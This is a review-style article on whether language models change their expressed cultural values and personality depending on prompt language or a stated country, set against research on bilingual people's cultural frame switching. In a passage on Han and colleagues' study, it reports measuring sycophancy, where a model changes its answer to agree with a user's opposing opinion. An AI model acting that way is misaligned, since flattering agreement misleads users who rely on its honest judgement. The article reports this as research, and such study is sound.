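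In the experiment on the causes of behaviour, each account came with four statements, which could concern the person's character or their circumstances, but the results give only one average difference per model. Unless Sun and Wang reversed the ratings for one kind of statement, a shift from character to circumstances would cancel out in that average. Qwen3 scored 0.57 points higher in Chinese according to the detailed results, but the paper's summary describes it as favouring English. GPT-4.1 and ERNIE 4.5 scored slightly lower in Chinese. Readers can't tell which of these models moved in the expected direction without knowing what a high score means.

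Sun and Wang also used instructions that discouraged models from showing cultural tendencies, which are largely a matter of what someone assumes when details are missing. In their sample prompt, they told models not to assume anything about cultural background and to give the neutral rating of 4 if a scenario lacked detail. They also asked for a reason with every answer to encourage more deliberate thinking, but this may have mattered less because the score comes before the reason in the sample output.

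Some of these weaknesses were hard to avoid because Lu and colleagues had not released their items or prompts. The critics had to write new ones from the published descriptions and the older studies behind them. The lack of released materials is also a problem for the original result. Sun and Wang note that six of the seven tasks drew on published scales, which were probably in the models' training data. A model may have learned from psychology papers how Chinese and American respondents tend to answer, and reproduced that pattern without any wider change in its values.

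The two teams disagree less about the cause than their titles suggest. As one alternative to "cultural cognition", Sun and Wang mention that Chinese training text may contain more collectivist themes, which is close to Lu and colleagues' own explanation. They mainly disagree about whether the effect is stable enough to count as a tendency of the models. Differences between versions could explain some of the conflict, since Sun and Wang tested newer GPT and ERNIE models than Lu and colleagues did.

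*Nature Human Behaviour* declined to publish the critique. According to Sun and Wang, the journal replied that the critique did not "fundamentally challenge or criticize its conclusions to the extent we look for". In an article that appeared three months after the critique but does not mention it, Lu and Zhang discussed the limits of their study with Dolan and acknowledged that other models or versions might behave differently.

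### Country of origin and language together

A third team, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), tested whether a model reflects the culture of the country where it was developed, and whether it switches cultural frames with the prompt language, as a bilingual person might. Their paper is titled *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*. Kaiping Peng had earlier helped to devise the fish task.

The researchers gave eight tasks to GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, and used the image generators DALL-E 3 and iRAG-1.0 for the tasks that required drawing. They ran each combination of developer and language 100 times at a temperature of 1. The table gives the main effects of language, averaged over the American and Chinese systems.

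| Measure | Expected in Chinese, from human studies | Chinese prompts | English prompts | Match with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in a generated landscape | More | 10.71 | 8.91 | Yes |
| Objects mentioned when describing a picture | More | 10.06 | 10.90 | Reversed |
| Individual causes of a colleague's lateness (1–7) | Lower | 4.68 | 4.74 | Yes |
| Collective causes of a colleague's lateness (1–7) | Higher | 3.05 | 2.93 | Yes |
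| Relational grouping of words | Higher | 7.10 | 7.04 | No clear difference |
| Excited feelings as an ideal | Lower | 4.12 | 4.52 | Yes |
| Calm feelings as an ideal | Higher | 4.72 | 4.93 | Reversed |

Prompt language had a moderate effect on the landscapes (*d* = 0.49). East Asians tend to put more objects in a landscape drawing than North Americans do, and the image generators added about two more objects when the prompt was in Chinese. East Asians also draw higher horizons, but horizon height in the generated images did not differ clearly between prompt languages.

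When GPT-4o and ERNIE described pictures in words, the difference was reversed (*d* = 0.36). Hu and colleagues suggest that English prompts simply lead to wordier answers. The counting may also have contributed, because two other language models, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, counted the objects in the descriptions and may count differently in Chinese and English text. Counting differences can't explain the landscape result, because the image contains the same objects whatever the language of the prompt.

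Americans tend to value excitement more than Chinese people do, and Chinese people tend to value calm more. When the models rated their ideal feelings, English prompts raised the ratings of excited feelings and calm feelings by almost the same amount (*d* = 0.93 and 0.92). This result would also occur if the models rated every pleasant feeling higher in English. The increase for excited feelings alone would have looked like an American frame, so researchers need to measure both. The models also used more words for both kinds of feeling when they described their ideal state in English, which could be because their English answers were longer.

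In English, ERNIE gave calm feelings an average rating of 5.00 in all 100 runs. Hu and colleagues attribute this to post-training, which they think makes models so uniformly positive that it hides any cultural differences. This is a conjecture, because they did not test a model without post-training.

The average for word grouping is misleading because language had large, opposite effects on the two models, which cancelled out. Hu and colleagues say they found no effect of language, and add that ERNIE shifted in the opposite direction to the one expected, scoring 5.30 for relational grouping in Chinese and 6.78 in English. If the two models averaged 7.10 in Chinese and 7.04 in English, GPT-4o must have scored 8.90 in Chinese and 7.30 in English. This 1.6-point shift is in the direction that Ji and colleagues found in people from mainland China and Taiwan, and given the spread of the scores,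 its *d* is about 1.3.

The models' countries of origin did not predict their answers any better. GPT-4o grouped words by their relations more often than ERNIE did, whereas among people, East Asians do this more often than Americans. ERNIE gave higher ratings than GPT-4o to both individual and collective causes of lateness, although people who favour one kind of explanation usually give less weight to the other.

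Hu and colleagues conclude that models neither represent their developers' culture nor switch frames as bilingual people do, and propose the term "machine culture" for the patterns they found. Their results justify this conclusion for the two models they tested. The term describes the inconsistency but cannot yet be used to predict which way a given model will shift on a new task.

### Opinions on public questions

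Psychologists' questionnaires may appear in models' training data, so *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) used 281 statements from an online debating site instead, such as "Organ donation should be mandatory". The researchers scored what agreeing with each statement implied on six cultural dimensions proposed by the psychologist Geert Hofstede. Agreeing with compulsory organ donation, for example, counts as strongly collectivist. They then had GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 consider arguments for and against each statement and give verdicts in English and Chinese.

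Language hardly affected individualism, the dimension closest to social orientation. On a scale from −2 to 2, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.15 in English and 0.12 in Chinese. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 were also slightly more individualistic in English, and Qwen2.5 was slightly more so in Chinese. The largest of the four differences was 0.10 points.

Negru and colleagues single out four significant language effects on other dimensions, but three of them are the opposite of the differences between Americans and Chinese people. In Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 was less accepting of unequal power and slightly less oriented towards the long term, and GPT-4.1 was more averse to uncertainty. Only GPT-4.1's stronger long-term orientation in Chinese (0.64, against 0.18 in English) fits the human pattern.

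The paper's main result is that models reflect the values of the country that developed them. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the paper compared American models answering in English with Chinese models answering in Chinese, so any difference could come from either the developer or the language. The main chart also includes only statements on which the two groups disagreed. If they had agreed on 90 out of 100 statements, a chart of the other ten would still show them far apart. When Negru and colleagues used all the statements, DeepSeek-R1 resembled the American models on several dimensions.

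The small language effects also call for caution. Google Translate produced the Chinese statements, and no Chinese speaker checked them. Asking for arguments on both sides may have led the models to similar conclusions in either language.

Studies of moral judgement find that language has more influence. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), the moral values stressed in a dilemma predicted whether models would call an action permissible, but these predictions differed strongly between languages. The differences only partly matched known cultural ones. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared models' answers with those of individual Chinese and American participants. On a questionnaire about moral values, prompting a model in the participants' language brought its answers closer to theirs more readily if the model came from their country. A Chinese prompt may therefore affect a Chinese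 model differently from an American one, which would help explain why studies with different models disagree.

The most consistent effect of language on models' values is in attitudes to mental illness. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two models generally gave more stigmatising answers in Chinese than in English across several established questionnaires. The paper does not settle whether this difference reflects Chinese attitudes or unreliable answers in one of the languages.

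Models sometimes fail to show a cultural difference found in people. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation* (2026) examined how people and models interpret "this" and "that" from their own and another person's perspective. Chinese speakers moved easily between the two perspectives, but the models answered almost the same way in Chinese and English, following a pattern closer to English usage. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices in four conditions differed between the two languages by at most 6 percentage points.

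### Which effects survive a change of task and model?

The table compares the original findings with the later tests of the same or similar measures.

| Measure | GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5 (Lu and colleagues) | Later tests |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping circles | More overlap in Chinese | Only ERNIE 4.5 changed its choices, on four items (Sun and Wang) |
| Individual or group | More interdependent in Chinese | Differences of 0.10 points or less in four models (Negru and colleagues) |
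| Causes of behaviour | More weight on circumstances in Chinese | Small shift in the same direction (Hu and colleagues); unclear (Sun and Wang) |
| Expected change | More change expected in Chinese | Higher ratings in Chinese for GPT-4.1, lower for Kimi K2, no clear difference for six models (Sun and Wang) |
| Logic or intuition | More valid arguments rejected in Chinese | No difference, but with implausibly low accuracy (Sun and Wang) |
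| Grouping of words | Not tested | More relational in Chinese for GPT-4o, less for ERNIE 4.5 (Hu and colleagues) |

Of these findings, the effect on explanations of behaviour has the strongest support. In two studies using different versions of the models, Chinese prompts led to more emphasis on circumstances or the group. This measure is also the closest to the original fish experiments. But the shift in the later study was small, at 0.12 points out of 7 for collective causes, and came from a single workplace scenario. For individual causes, a shift appeared in ERNIE 4.5 but not in GPT-4o.

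Outside the original study, there is little evidence that models' social orientation changes with language. ERNIE 4.5's choice of circles supports such a change, but the four models that judged debate statements were about equally individualistic in both languages. No later study has given the original collectivism questionnaires to a wide range of models, so the finding remains largely untested.

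Prompt language can affect the values and thinking styles that models express. Qwen3, GPT-4o and ERNIE all gave clearly different answers in Chinese and English on at least one task. The cultural explanation predicts the direction of the difference, but that direction rarely carries over to another model or task. The newest models in these three later studies date from 2025, so newer models may differ again.

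The results for ERNIE 4.5 are the hardest to reconcile with the idea of a cultural frame. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, prompting it in Chinese moved its explanations of lateness towards the East Asian pattern but its grouping of words away from it. GPT-4o's grouping shifted strongly towards the East Asian pattern, but its ratings of individual causes showed no such shift. If Chinese had activated one connected set of cultural ideas in either model, both measures should have moved in the same direction.

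## Is it the language or the stated country that moves a model?

A prompt in Hindi can affect a model's answer in two ways. The language itself may make some answers more likely, as cultural frame switching would suggest, or it may indicate that the user is probably Indian. Comparing Hindi answers with English ones can't separate these effects, because the language and the user's likely country change together.

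Researchers can separate the effects of language and stated country by writing a prompt in English and in Hindi, each with and without a country label such as "I am from India", which gives four prompts. Dylman and Zakrisson used a similar design with people, crossing two languages with two imagined employers.

If Hindi is only a clue to the user's country, the language should make no difference once the user has named the country. If the Hindi items are worded more strongly than the English ones, the language effect should be about the same whether or not the user names a country. If Hindi activates Indian cultural ideas, it should move answers in the same direction as naming India does, or add little if naming India has already activated those ideas.

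### Advice on ten personal dilemmas

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) used this design to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model gave advice on ten dilemmas. In one, a woman's husband and both their families expect her to give up her career after the wedding. In another, a student wants to leave a degree course that their parents went into debt to pay for.

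The study covered Nigeria, India, China, Russia, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea, Germany, Japan and the United States. For every country except the United States, the models received each dilemma in the local language without a label, in the local language with one, and in English with one. The English prompt without a label is the same for every country, so it needed only one run, and Jeripity Venkata counted it as the American baseline. The models gave 840 answers in all.

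Two other language models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, rated each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata averaged their ratings. In English, the average across the three tested models was 4.23 without a label and 3.71 with one. In the local languages, it was 3.94 without a label and 3.74 with one.

The table shows the effects for each model. Negative numbers mean more collectivist advice.

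| Model | Naming the country, in English (*d*) | Using the local language, no country named (*d*) | Using the local language, country named (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.21 | −0.75 | +0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.61 | −0.32 | +0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.55 | −0.39 | −0.14 |

All three models gave more collectivist advice when the user named a country, and this had a larger effect than language alone. The estimates are imprecise because the baseline has only ten answers per model. For Claude, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of naming a country runs from −1.35 to 0.13, so it includes zero.

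The two judges also knew which country the user came from, so they might have rated the same advice differently for an Indian and an American. Nigeria provides a check because the study treated English as its local language, so the Nigerian prompts without a label should have been identical to the American baseline. Their answers averaged 4.17, close to the baseline's 4.23, which suggests that knowing the country hardly affected the judges in this case. Adding "I am from Nigeria" lowered the average to about 3.8 without changing the language or the judges' information, which makes this the study's cleanest evidence for a label effect.

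Jeripity Venkata also reports that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than people's own values in the countries concerned, based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. That comparison is doubtful because another paper describes the same survey questions differently. Jeripity Venkata uses questions 71 and 75 to measure attitudes to authority and to women's careers, and question 45 for divorce. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same wave of the survey, lists questions 71 and 75 under trust in institutions and question 45 under traditional authority. The comparison of language with label doesn't depend on the survey.

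### Opposite language effects in Claude and Gemini

Once the user had named a country, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice more collectivist (*p* = 0.017) and Gemini's more individualist (*p* = 0.034). These opposite shifts don't show in the average across the three models, which was 3.71 in English and 3.74 in the local languages.

These shifts are hard to explain if each language carries one cultural frame. If Hindi activated Indian ideas about family and duty that models learn from Hindi text, the effect might be stronger in some models than in others, and there might be no effect if the label had already activated those ideas. But Hindi should not make one model's advice more collectivist and another's more individualist. Bicultural people can react to the same cue in opposite ways, depending on how compatible they find their two cultures, but nobody has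 identified a similar difference between Claude and Gemini.

Gemini's results are also inconsistent with a single frame. The local language made its advice more collectivist when the prompt had no country label, but more individualist when it had one. This may be because "I am from India" stands out more in an English message, where nothing else suggests India, than in a Hindi one.

Each shift is small, at about 0.14 points on a five-point scale, and neither is clearly significant after the usual correction for testing three models. The difference between Claude and Gemini, 0.28 points, is better supported. If the two models responded to language in the same way, the chance of seeing a gap this large would be well under 1%, according to a rough calculation from the published figures. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence because it treats answers to the same ten dilemmas as independent.

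The judges apparently read the answers in their original languages, so they may have rated Hindi text differently from English text. Google Translate may also have changed the tone of the dilemmas. But either problem should shift Claude's and Gemini's ratings in the same direction, so neither easily explains the difference between the two models.

Jeripity Venkata concludes that GPT-5.4 responds to the stated country regardless of language. The evidence is weak because GPT-5.4's shift of 0.09 points, though not significant (*p* = 0.097), was two-thirds the size of Gemini's and could be real.

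### Chinese prompts and Chinese labels

*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025) gave six models the 24-item Values Survey Module, the questionnaire behind Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. The prompts were in English or Chinese, and they either assigned the model a nationality, American or Chinese, or assigned none. The Chinese version of this instruction was "You are an average person from China answering a survey question." Each model completed the survey 20 times under each of the six combinations of language and nationality.

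For each model and condition, Luther and Brown added up the distances between the model's scores and a country's published scores on the six dimensions. They called a total of 90 or less strong alignment with the country, and a higher total of up to 120 soft alignment. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both aligned with China, but in response to different cues. GPT-4.1's total was 89 when prompted in Chinese without a label and 161 in English with the Chinese label. GPT-4o's total was 186 with Chinese alone and 115 with the English label.

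Luther and Brown conclude that GPT-5 and the two DeepSeek models align closely with the United States and not with China, whichever cue they receive. For GPT-5, this holds only when the language changes and no label is given. Its distance from the United States rose from 77 to 99 points when it was prompted in Chinese, but to 268 when it was prompted in English with the Chinese label. GPT-5 responded to the label, although it still ended up 164 points from China.

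The individualism results show how GPT-5's answers could shift so far and still miss the published scores, which are 91 for the United States and 20 for China.

| Model | English, no label | English, Chinese label | Chinese, no label | Chinese, Chinese label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52 | 34 | 43 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 43 | 94 | 62 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78 | 47 | 52 | 45 |
| GPT-5 | 85 | −6 | 82 | 48 |
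| DeepSeek-V3 | 96 | 10 | 103 | 97 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 104 | 43 | 64 | 59 |
| Average | 79 | 28 | 73 | 60 |

When an English prompt named China as the country, GPT-5 overshot China's score. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) found a similar pattern with English prompts that named several countries. GPT-5's individualism score was 92 for France and 88 for the United States, but between −4 and 13 for Japan, China, India and Iran. Like a stereotype, it separated Western countries from Asian ones but made little distinction among the four Asian countries.

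In Luther and Brown's results, the Chinese label lowered individualism by an average of 51 points in English but only 13 in Chinese. With this label, five of the six models were therefore more individualist in Chinese than in English, the reverse of what a Chinese cultural frame would predict. Gemini showed the same reversal in its advice. English text about China may exaggerate Chinese collectivism more than Chinese text does, but neither study examined the models' training data.

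Small differences in the table mean little, because the individualism score is based on only four items, and a one-point change in the average answer to one of them moves the score by 35 points.

It is also hard to say how "close" a model is to a country. Asseri and Asseri (2026) explain in *Calibrated to Whom?* that each Hofstede score includes a constant chosen by the researcher, and that the constants behind the published country scores are unknown. A different constant could move every model closer to China or further away, but it would not change the size of a shift between two prompts, because the same constant applies to both. The shifts are therefore better evidence than the distances.

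### GPT-4's simulated Americans and South Koreans

An earlier experiment found that language could matter more than the stated country for some personality traits. In August 2023, Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak had GPT-4 play an adult from the United States or South Korea (*Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality*, 2025). It completed a ten-item Big Five questionnaire 1,000 times for each combination of country and language. In earlier human studies, South Koreans had scored lower than Americans on all five traits, with emotional stability scored instead of its opposite, neuroticism.

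GPT-4's simulated Koreans also scored lower on all five traits in English. In Korean, they scored lower on four and slightly higher on agreeableness. Most of the expected differences therefore appeared in both languages, so GPT-4 did not need a Korean prompt to produce them.

Niszczota and colleagues matched their main test to the human studies by comparing American characters answering in English with Korean characters answering in Korean. This changes both the language and the stated country, but the published averages make it possible to separate their effects. In the table, the label effect is the average change from an American to a Korean character, and the language effect is the average change from English to Korean. Each trait is scored from 2 to 14.

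| Trait | Label effect | Language effect | Koreans compared with Americans in human studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −1.10 | +0.66 | −0.41 |
| Agreeableness | −0.09 | −0.66 | −0.96 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.14 | −0.86 | −1.38 |
| Emotional stability | −0.18 | −0.37 | −1.30 |
| Openness | −0.48 | −0.25 | −2.30 |

The main test showed a large difference in conscientiousness (*d* = 1.10), but most of it came from the language. In English alone, the difference between the simulated Americans and Koreans was small (*d* = 0.18).

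On four traits, the language effects match the direction of the human differences. A Korean frame could explain this, but so could the items themselves. As with the Spanish items in the 2006 research, Korean items that are harder to agree with would lower both Koreans' scores and GPT-4's. The extraversion results are evidence against a single frame, because naming South Korea lowered GPT-4's score while using Korean raised it.

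### Knowing about a culture and being shifted by its language

Label experiments mainly test what a model can do with its knowledge of a culture. When a prompt asks GPT-4 to play a Korean, it can draw on whatever its training text contained about Koreans, accurate or not. GPT-4o did the same kind of thing when Amidei and colleagues asked it to play people from five English-speaking countries. In cultural frame switching, by contrast, nobody asks for a Korean or American answer. A bilingual woman can describe in English how her Mexican relatives would answer a question, but this doesn't show that her own answers change when she speaks Spanish.

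The statement "I am from India" is a cultural cue, but it also gives an adviser a good reason to consider how the user's family and neighbours might react. An adviser with only one culture could consider this too.

Models seem better at predicting a country's answers than at shifting towards them when only the language changes. Wedgwood and colleagues gave 101 questions from the World Values Survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3. Compared with English prompts that named no country, prompts in another language moved three of the four models slightly away from the answers of people interviewed in that language. Asking how someone from a particular country would answer moved all four closer to that country's real answers.

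The models' answers changed by 0.11 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1 when only the language changed, and by 0.15 to 0.17 when the user also named a country. However, Wedgwood and colleagues always named the country in the local language, so their experiment can't show how much naming it in English would have changed the answers.

In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) gave ten models 63 survey items in 11 languages, with and without an instruction to answer from a particular cultural perspective. The instruction brought the models' answers closer to those of people in the relevant country than changing the language did. Combining the instruction with the local language brought them no closer than giving the instruction in English. The models could apparently draw on what they had learned about these countries' values just as well in English.

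### What language adds once the country is named

Language can still affect a model's answers when the prompt names a country, but much of that effect may come from the wording of the questionnaire. Asseri and Asseri tested this with JEV, a model released in September 2026 that gives a probability for each answer option instead of writing text. They had it answer the Values Survey Module in English and Arabic, as Saudi and as American characters, and compared the results. In one part of the experiment, they varied the language of the instructions and the language of the items separately.

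The researchers measured how much of the difference between the two countries' published scores JEV reproduced, with 100% meaning a full-sized shift in the expected direction. With English items, JEV reproduced 104% of the difference when the instructions were in English and 97% when they were in Arabic. With Arabic items, it reproduced 72% and 70%, respectively. The language of the items therefore mattered much more than the language of the instructions that named the country.

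Arabic instructions had no clear effect, though they should have had one if Arabic activated a Saudi frame. Instead, the Arabic items seem to bring out less of the contrast between Saudi and American characters. For example, JEV's Saudi characters agreed more strongly than its American ones that employees should never break an organisation's rules, but only in English. Asseri and Asseri used a single Arabic translation, so they can't tell whether the cause is Arabic in general or the wording of that translation.

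Switching to Arabic did not have the same effect as the label either. When JEV was given no character to play, its Arabic answers differed from its English ones in the expected direction on only one of the six dimensions in the main version of the test.

*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) compared advice written in a language with English advice from a simulated native speaker of that language, and found that language and label are not interchangeable in open-ended advice either.

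None of these experiments used the kind of cue that Hong, Chiu and Kung gave their students. A closer equivalent would be to show a model a picture of the Great Wall or the Statue of Liberty and then ask an unrelated question in English, without saying where the user comes from. If the answers shifted in the same direction as they did with a Chinese prompt, neither translation nor a stated nationality could explain the shift. Many current models accept images, so researchers could run this test now. *Prompt and Prejudice* (Rajesh, 2026) runs a related test of whether names alone can shift a model's values, although a name is still a clue to who someone is.

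Researchers could also pair a country with an unrelated language, such as by writing "I am from India" in Korean. If Korean and Hindi changed the advice in the same way, the change would more likely come from leaving English than from anything specific to Indian culture. Using several independent translations of each item would show how much of the remaining effect comes from the language and how much from one translator's choices.

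## Does behaviour change along with the questionnaire answers?

A bilingual woman who scores lower on agreeableness in Spanish isn't necessarily less friendly when she speaks it, so researchers have to observe how she behaves in each language. A language model's scores may not match its behaviour either, so researchers can look at what it does, such as the advice it gives or how it comes across in conversation.

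### Simpatía and modesty

In the 2006 research, agreeableness scores were lower among Mexicans than Americans, and lower in Spanish than in English. This was puzzling because the Latin American ideal of simpatía calls for people to be friendly, polite and sympathetic. Ramírez-Esparza, Gosling and Pennebaker (2008), in *Paradox lost*, proposed that simpatía also includes modesty, so someone who holds this ideal tries to be good company but avoids boasting about it. A questionnaire in Spanish would bring the ideal to mind and lead people to rate themselves lower, even if they were no less kind.

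To test this, the researchers asked Mexican American bilinguals to rate their own simpatía in English and in Spanish. They also assessed how much simpatía the participants showed during a social task in each language. As predicted, the self-ratings were lower in Spanish, and the researchers concluded that modesty was lowering them. Rodríguez-Arauz and colleagues, including Ramírez-Esparza, later cited this work when they described a discrepancy between Mexicans' self-reports and their behaviour.

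Such a discrepancy is a good reason not to treat a lower Spanish score as a sign of less friendly behaviour. It is weaker evidence that modesty explains the score, because a faulty translation could also lower the ratings without changing how anyone behaves.

Researchers could separate these explanations by asking bilinguals to rate a close friend as well as themselves. Modesty should lower only what people write about themselves, while a badly translated item should lower both ratings:

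modesty effect = (self in Spanish − self in English) − (friend in Spanish − friend in English)

Suppose people's ratings of their own agreeableness fall from 4.0 in English to 3.8 in Spanish. If their ratings of friends also fall, from 4.1 to 3.9, the modesty effect is zero and the wording is the more likely cause. If their ratings of friends stay at 4.1, the effect is −0.2, which the wording can't easily explain. The test is imperfect because simpatía might also make people rate their friends more generously in Spanish.

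Modesty also fits some of the earlier findings better than others. If people answer more modestly in Spanish, they should score lower on every flattering trait and higher on neuroticism. The 2006 results for extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness match this, but the bilinguals in the 2024 study reported less neuroticism in Spanish, and the bicultural women studied by Luna and colleagues rated themselves as more assertive in Spanish.

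It is also uncertain how modest Latin Americans are about themselves. In *Self-Enhancement in Latin America*, Salvador, Idrovo Carlier and colleagues (2025) point out that Latin Americans value uniqueness and positivity, as European Americans do, although psychologists usually class them as interdependent. They call it an open question whether valuing positivity leads people to see themselves too favourably. Research on Mexican personality in *Simpatía, Modestia y Arrogancia* suggests that simpatía and modesty are distinct traits that people use differently to make a good impression. If so, researchers could measure modesty separately and check whether the most modest bilinguals lower their ratings most in Spanish.

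### Conversations in Hong Kong

In Hong Kong, by contrast, behaviour changed in the same direction as the questionnaire answers. In *Two languages, two personalities?*, Chen and Bond (2010) ran two studies of Chinese–English bilinguals. In one, participants completed personality questionnaires in Chinese or English about themselves, a typical native speaker of Chinese and a typical native speaker of English. The ratings of typical speakers measured participants' stereotypes, which most studies of bilingual personality don't do. In the other, the researchers collected data from the same people at three points in time, using written questionnaires and real conversations with interviewers of different ethnicities.

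Language, the interviewer's ethnicity and participants' beliefs about how speakers of each language typically behave affected various traits across the self-reports and the observed conversations. Self-ratings and observers' ratings of extraversion and openness were both higher in English.

Later accounts differ on how language and the interviewer's ethnicity together affected students' behaviour. Scientific American's *Polyglots Might Have Multiple Personalities* reports that language had an effect, and that the interviewer's ethnicity also had one whichever language students spoke. MPI TalkLing's *Do bilinguals switch between personalities when they switch languages?*, an article for general readers, reports that language made a difference only when the interviewer was Chinese, and that students with a white interviewer seemed extraverted, open and assertive in either language.

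Both accounts could be correct. Suppose observers rated students' assertiveness at an average of 3.0 when they spoke Cantonese with a Chinese interviewer, 3.4 when they spoke English with a Chinese interviewer, and 3.8 when they spoke either language with a white interviewer. Students would then be more assertive in English on average (3.6 versus 3.4) and more assertive with a white interviewer in both languages, but changing the language would affect them only with a Chinese interviewer.

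If so, a white interviewer may have brought English speakers' norms to mind so strongly that the language had no further effect. Students may just as easily have adjusted to what they thought each interviewer expected.

Observers rated the students as more outgoing in English, even though it was their second language and a weaker command of it should have made them seem quieter. This is evidence against language ability as the explanation for the difference. But the observers could hear which language a student was speaking. If they thought of English speakers as assertive, they may have rated the same behaviour differently in the two languages.

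Chen and Bond suggest that using a second language brings to mind the traits people associate with its speakers, and that people then behave in ways that suit the situation. They call this cultural accommodation. Unlike cultural frame switching, it could apply to people who are bilingual but not bicultural, because they need only an idea of how speakers of the second language behave.

### Self-descriptions without a questionnaire

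Rodríguez-Arauz and colleagues avoided translated items by letting people describe themselves freely. The final sample was 193 Mexican-Americans who all identified as bicultural. About three-quarters were born in the United States and the rest in Mexico. The order of the languages varied between participants, so practice alone can't explain a difference between English and Spanish.

The researchers used software to find the content words that appeared in at least 3.5% of the essays in each language. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method, to group words that tended to occur in the same essays. A group containing "parents", "friend" and "boyfriend", for example, would suggest that some writers were thinking about themselves in terms of relationships. The researchers chose a name for each group.

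They based their predictions on an earlier study of 560 Americans writing in English and 496 Mexicans writing in Spanish. In that study, groups of words about fun, college and abstract ideas about life had appeared only in the Americans' essays, and groups about relationships and simpatía only in the Mexicans'. As expected, American themes were more prominent in the bilinguals' English essays and Mexican themes in their Spanish ones. The researchers also looked for themes common to both languages.

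This result is useful evidence that language changes what people think about when they describe themselves, because no rating scale or translated item could have created it. It doesn't show that culture is the cause. Grosjean's explanation, that the situation changes, fits equally well, because a student may study in English and speak Spanish with her family. The sample included no one who was bilingual but not bicultural, so the researchers couldn't check whether such people differ.

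The English essays were also longer than the Spanish ones, averaging 186 words compared with 158. They supplied 233 frequent words for the analysis, while the Spanish essays supplied 144. Some themes may be missing from the Spanish results because there was less text to analyse.

The earlier essays don't fit the modesty explanation well. The words that defined simpatía in the Mexicans' self-descriptions included "kind", "noble", "affectionate" and "honest", and the Americans used no comparable group of words. People too modest to agree that they are considerate might also avoid calling themselves noble. Perhaps modesty affects how highly people rate themselves on a quality more than whether they mention it.

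### Do models act as they describe themselves?

Personality questionnaires are useful to psychologists partly because people's scores help to predict their behaviour. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether the same is true of language models' scores. They gave 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Big Five Inventory and a self-control questionnaire, then set them tasks adapted from psychology experiments.

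One task measured risk-taking. The model was told that good cards would earn points and bad ones would lose them, then chose how many of 32 cards to turn over. Another measured sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user. After the model answered a moral dilemma, the researchers presented the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion and recorded whether the model changed its answer. Other tasks measured social bias and whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

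Han and colleagues used research on people to predict how each trait should relate to each task. Extraverts, for example, should take more risks. Only about 24% of the relationships were statistically significant in the models, and 52% of those were in the direction found in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest models did somewhat better. Counting all relationships, significant or not, 64% were in the human direction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for the largest Qwen3 model, but only the Qwen3 result was clearly above chance.

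These figures probably make the gap between self-report and behaviour look more surprising than it is. Questionnaires predict human behaviour because people with higher scores tend to act differently from people with lower scores. Han and colleagues analysed each model separately, so they were comparing runs of the same model that differed only in the general instructions, the temperature and the random draws. That is like testing whether one woman gambles more on days when she scores slightly higher for extraversion. One would expect a weak relationship even if her extraversion influenced how much she gambled overall.

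Their experiment with assigned personalities avoids this problem because it changed the self-reports substantially. When the researchers told models to be agreeable, the models rated themselves as much more agreeable but were no more likely to give in to a user's opinion (*p* = 0.67). Giving a model such an instruction is also closer to changing the prompt language, since both change what the model reads but not its internal numbers. A model's self-description can therefore change a lot without a matching change in a task where agreeableness makes a difference in people. The researchers didn't vary the language, so a shift caused by language might still carry over to behaviour better than one caused by an instruction.

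Han and colleagues also compared six small models before and after post-training. After post-training, the models' self-reported openness and agreeableness were higher, their self-reported neuroticism was lower, and most of their scores varied less between runs. Post-training thus produces stable, attractive scores, but these don't guarantee that the model will act accordingly.

### Conversations in English and Japanese

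Observers can also judge a model's personality from its behaviour, as they did with the students in Hong Kong. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* used GPT-5.2 to generate 1,080 ten-turn dialogues in English and 1,080 in Japanese. The researchers told one speaker in each dialogue to be a chat partner, a salesperson or a customer, and in some dialogues also gave it a strong trait, such as extraversion, or an emotional or rational style. They generated 20 dialogues in each language for each of the 54 combinations of instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated that speaker on the Big Five from 1 to 5.

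The researchers summarised the differences between languages with the root-mean-square error. For each combination of instructions, they squared the difference between the average English and Japanese ratings. They then averaged the squares and took the square root, which gives the typical size of a difference but not its direction. The right-hand column of the table gives the same measure for the differences between two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o3-mini, which rated the same English dialogues.

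| Trait | English compared with Japanese | One judge compared with another |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Neuroticism | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Openness | 0.35 | 0.44 |

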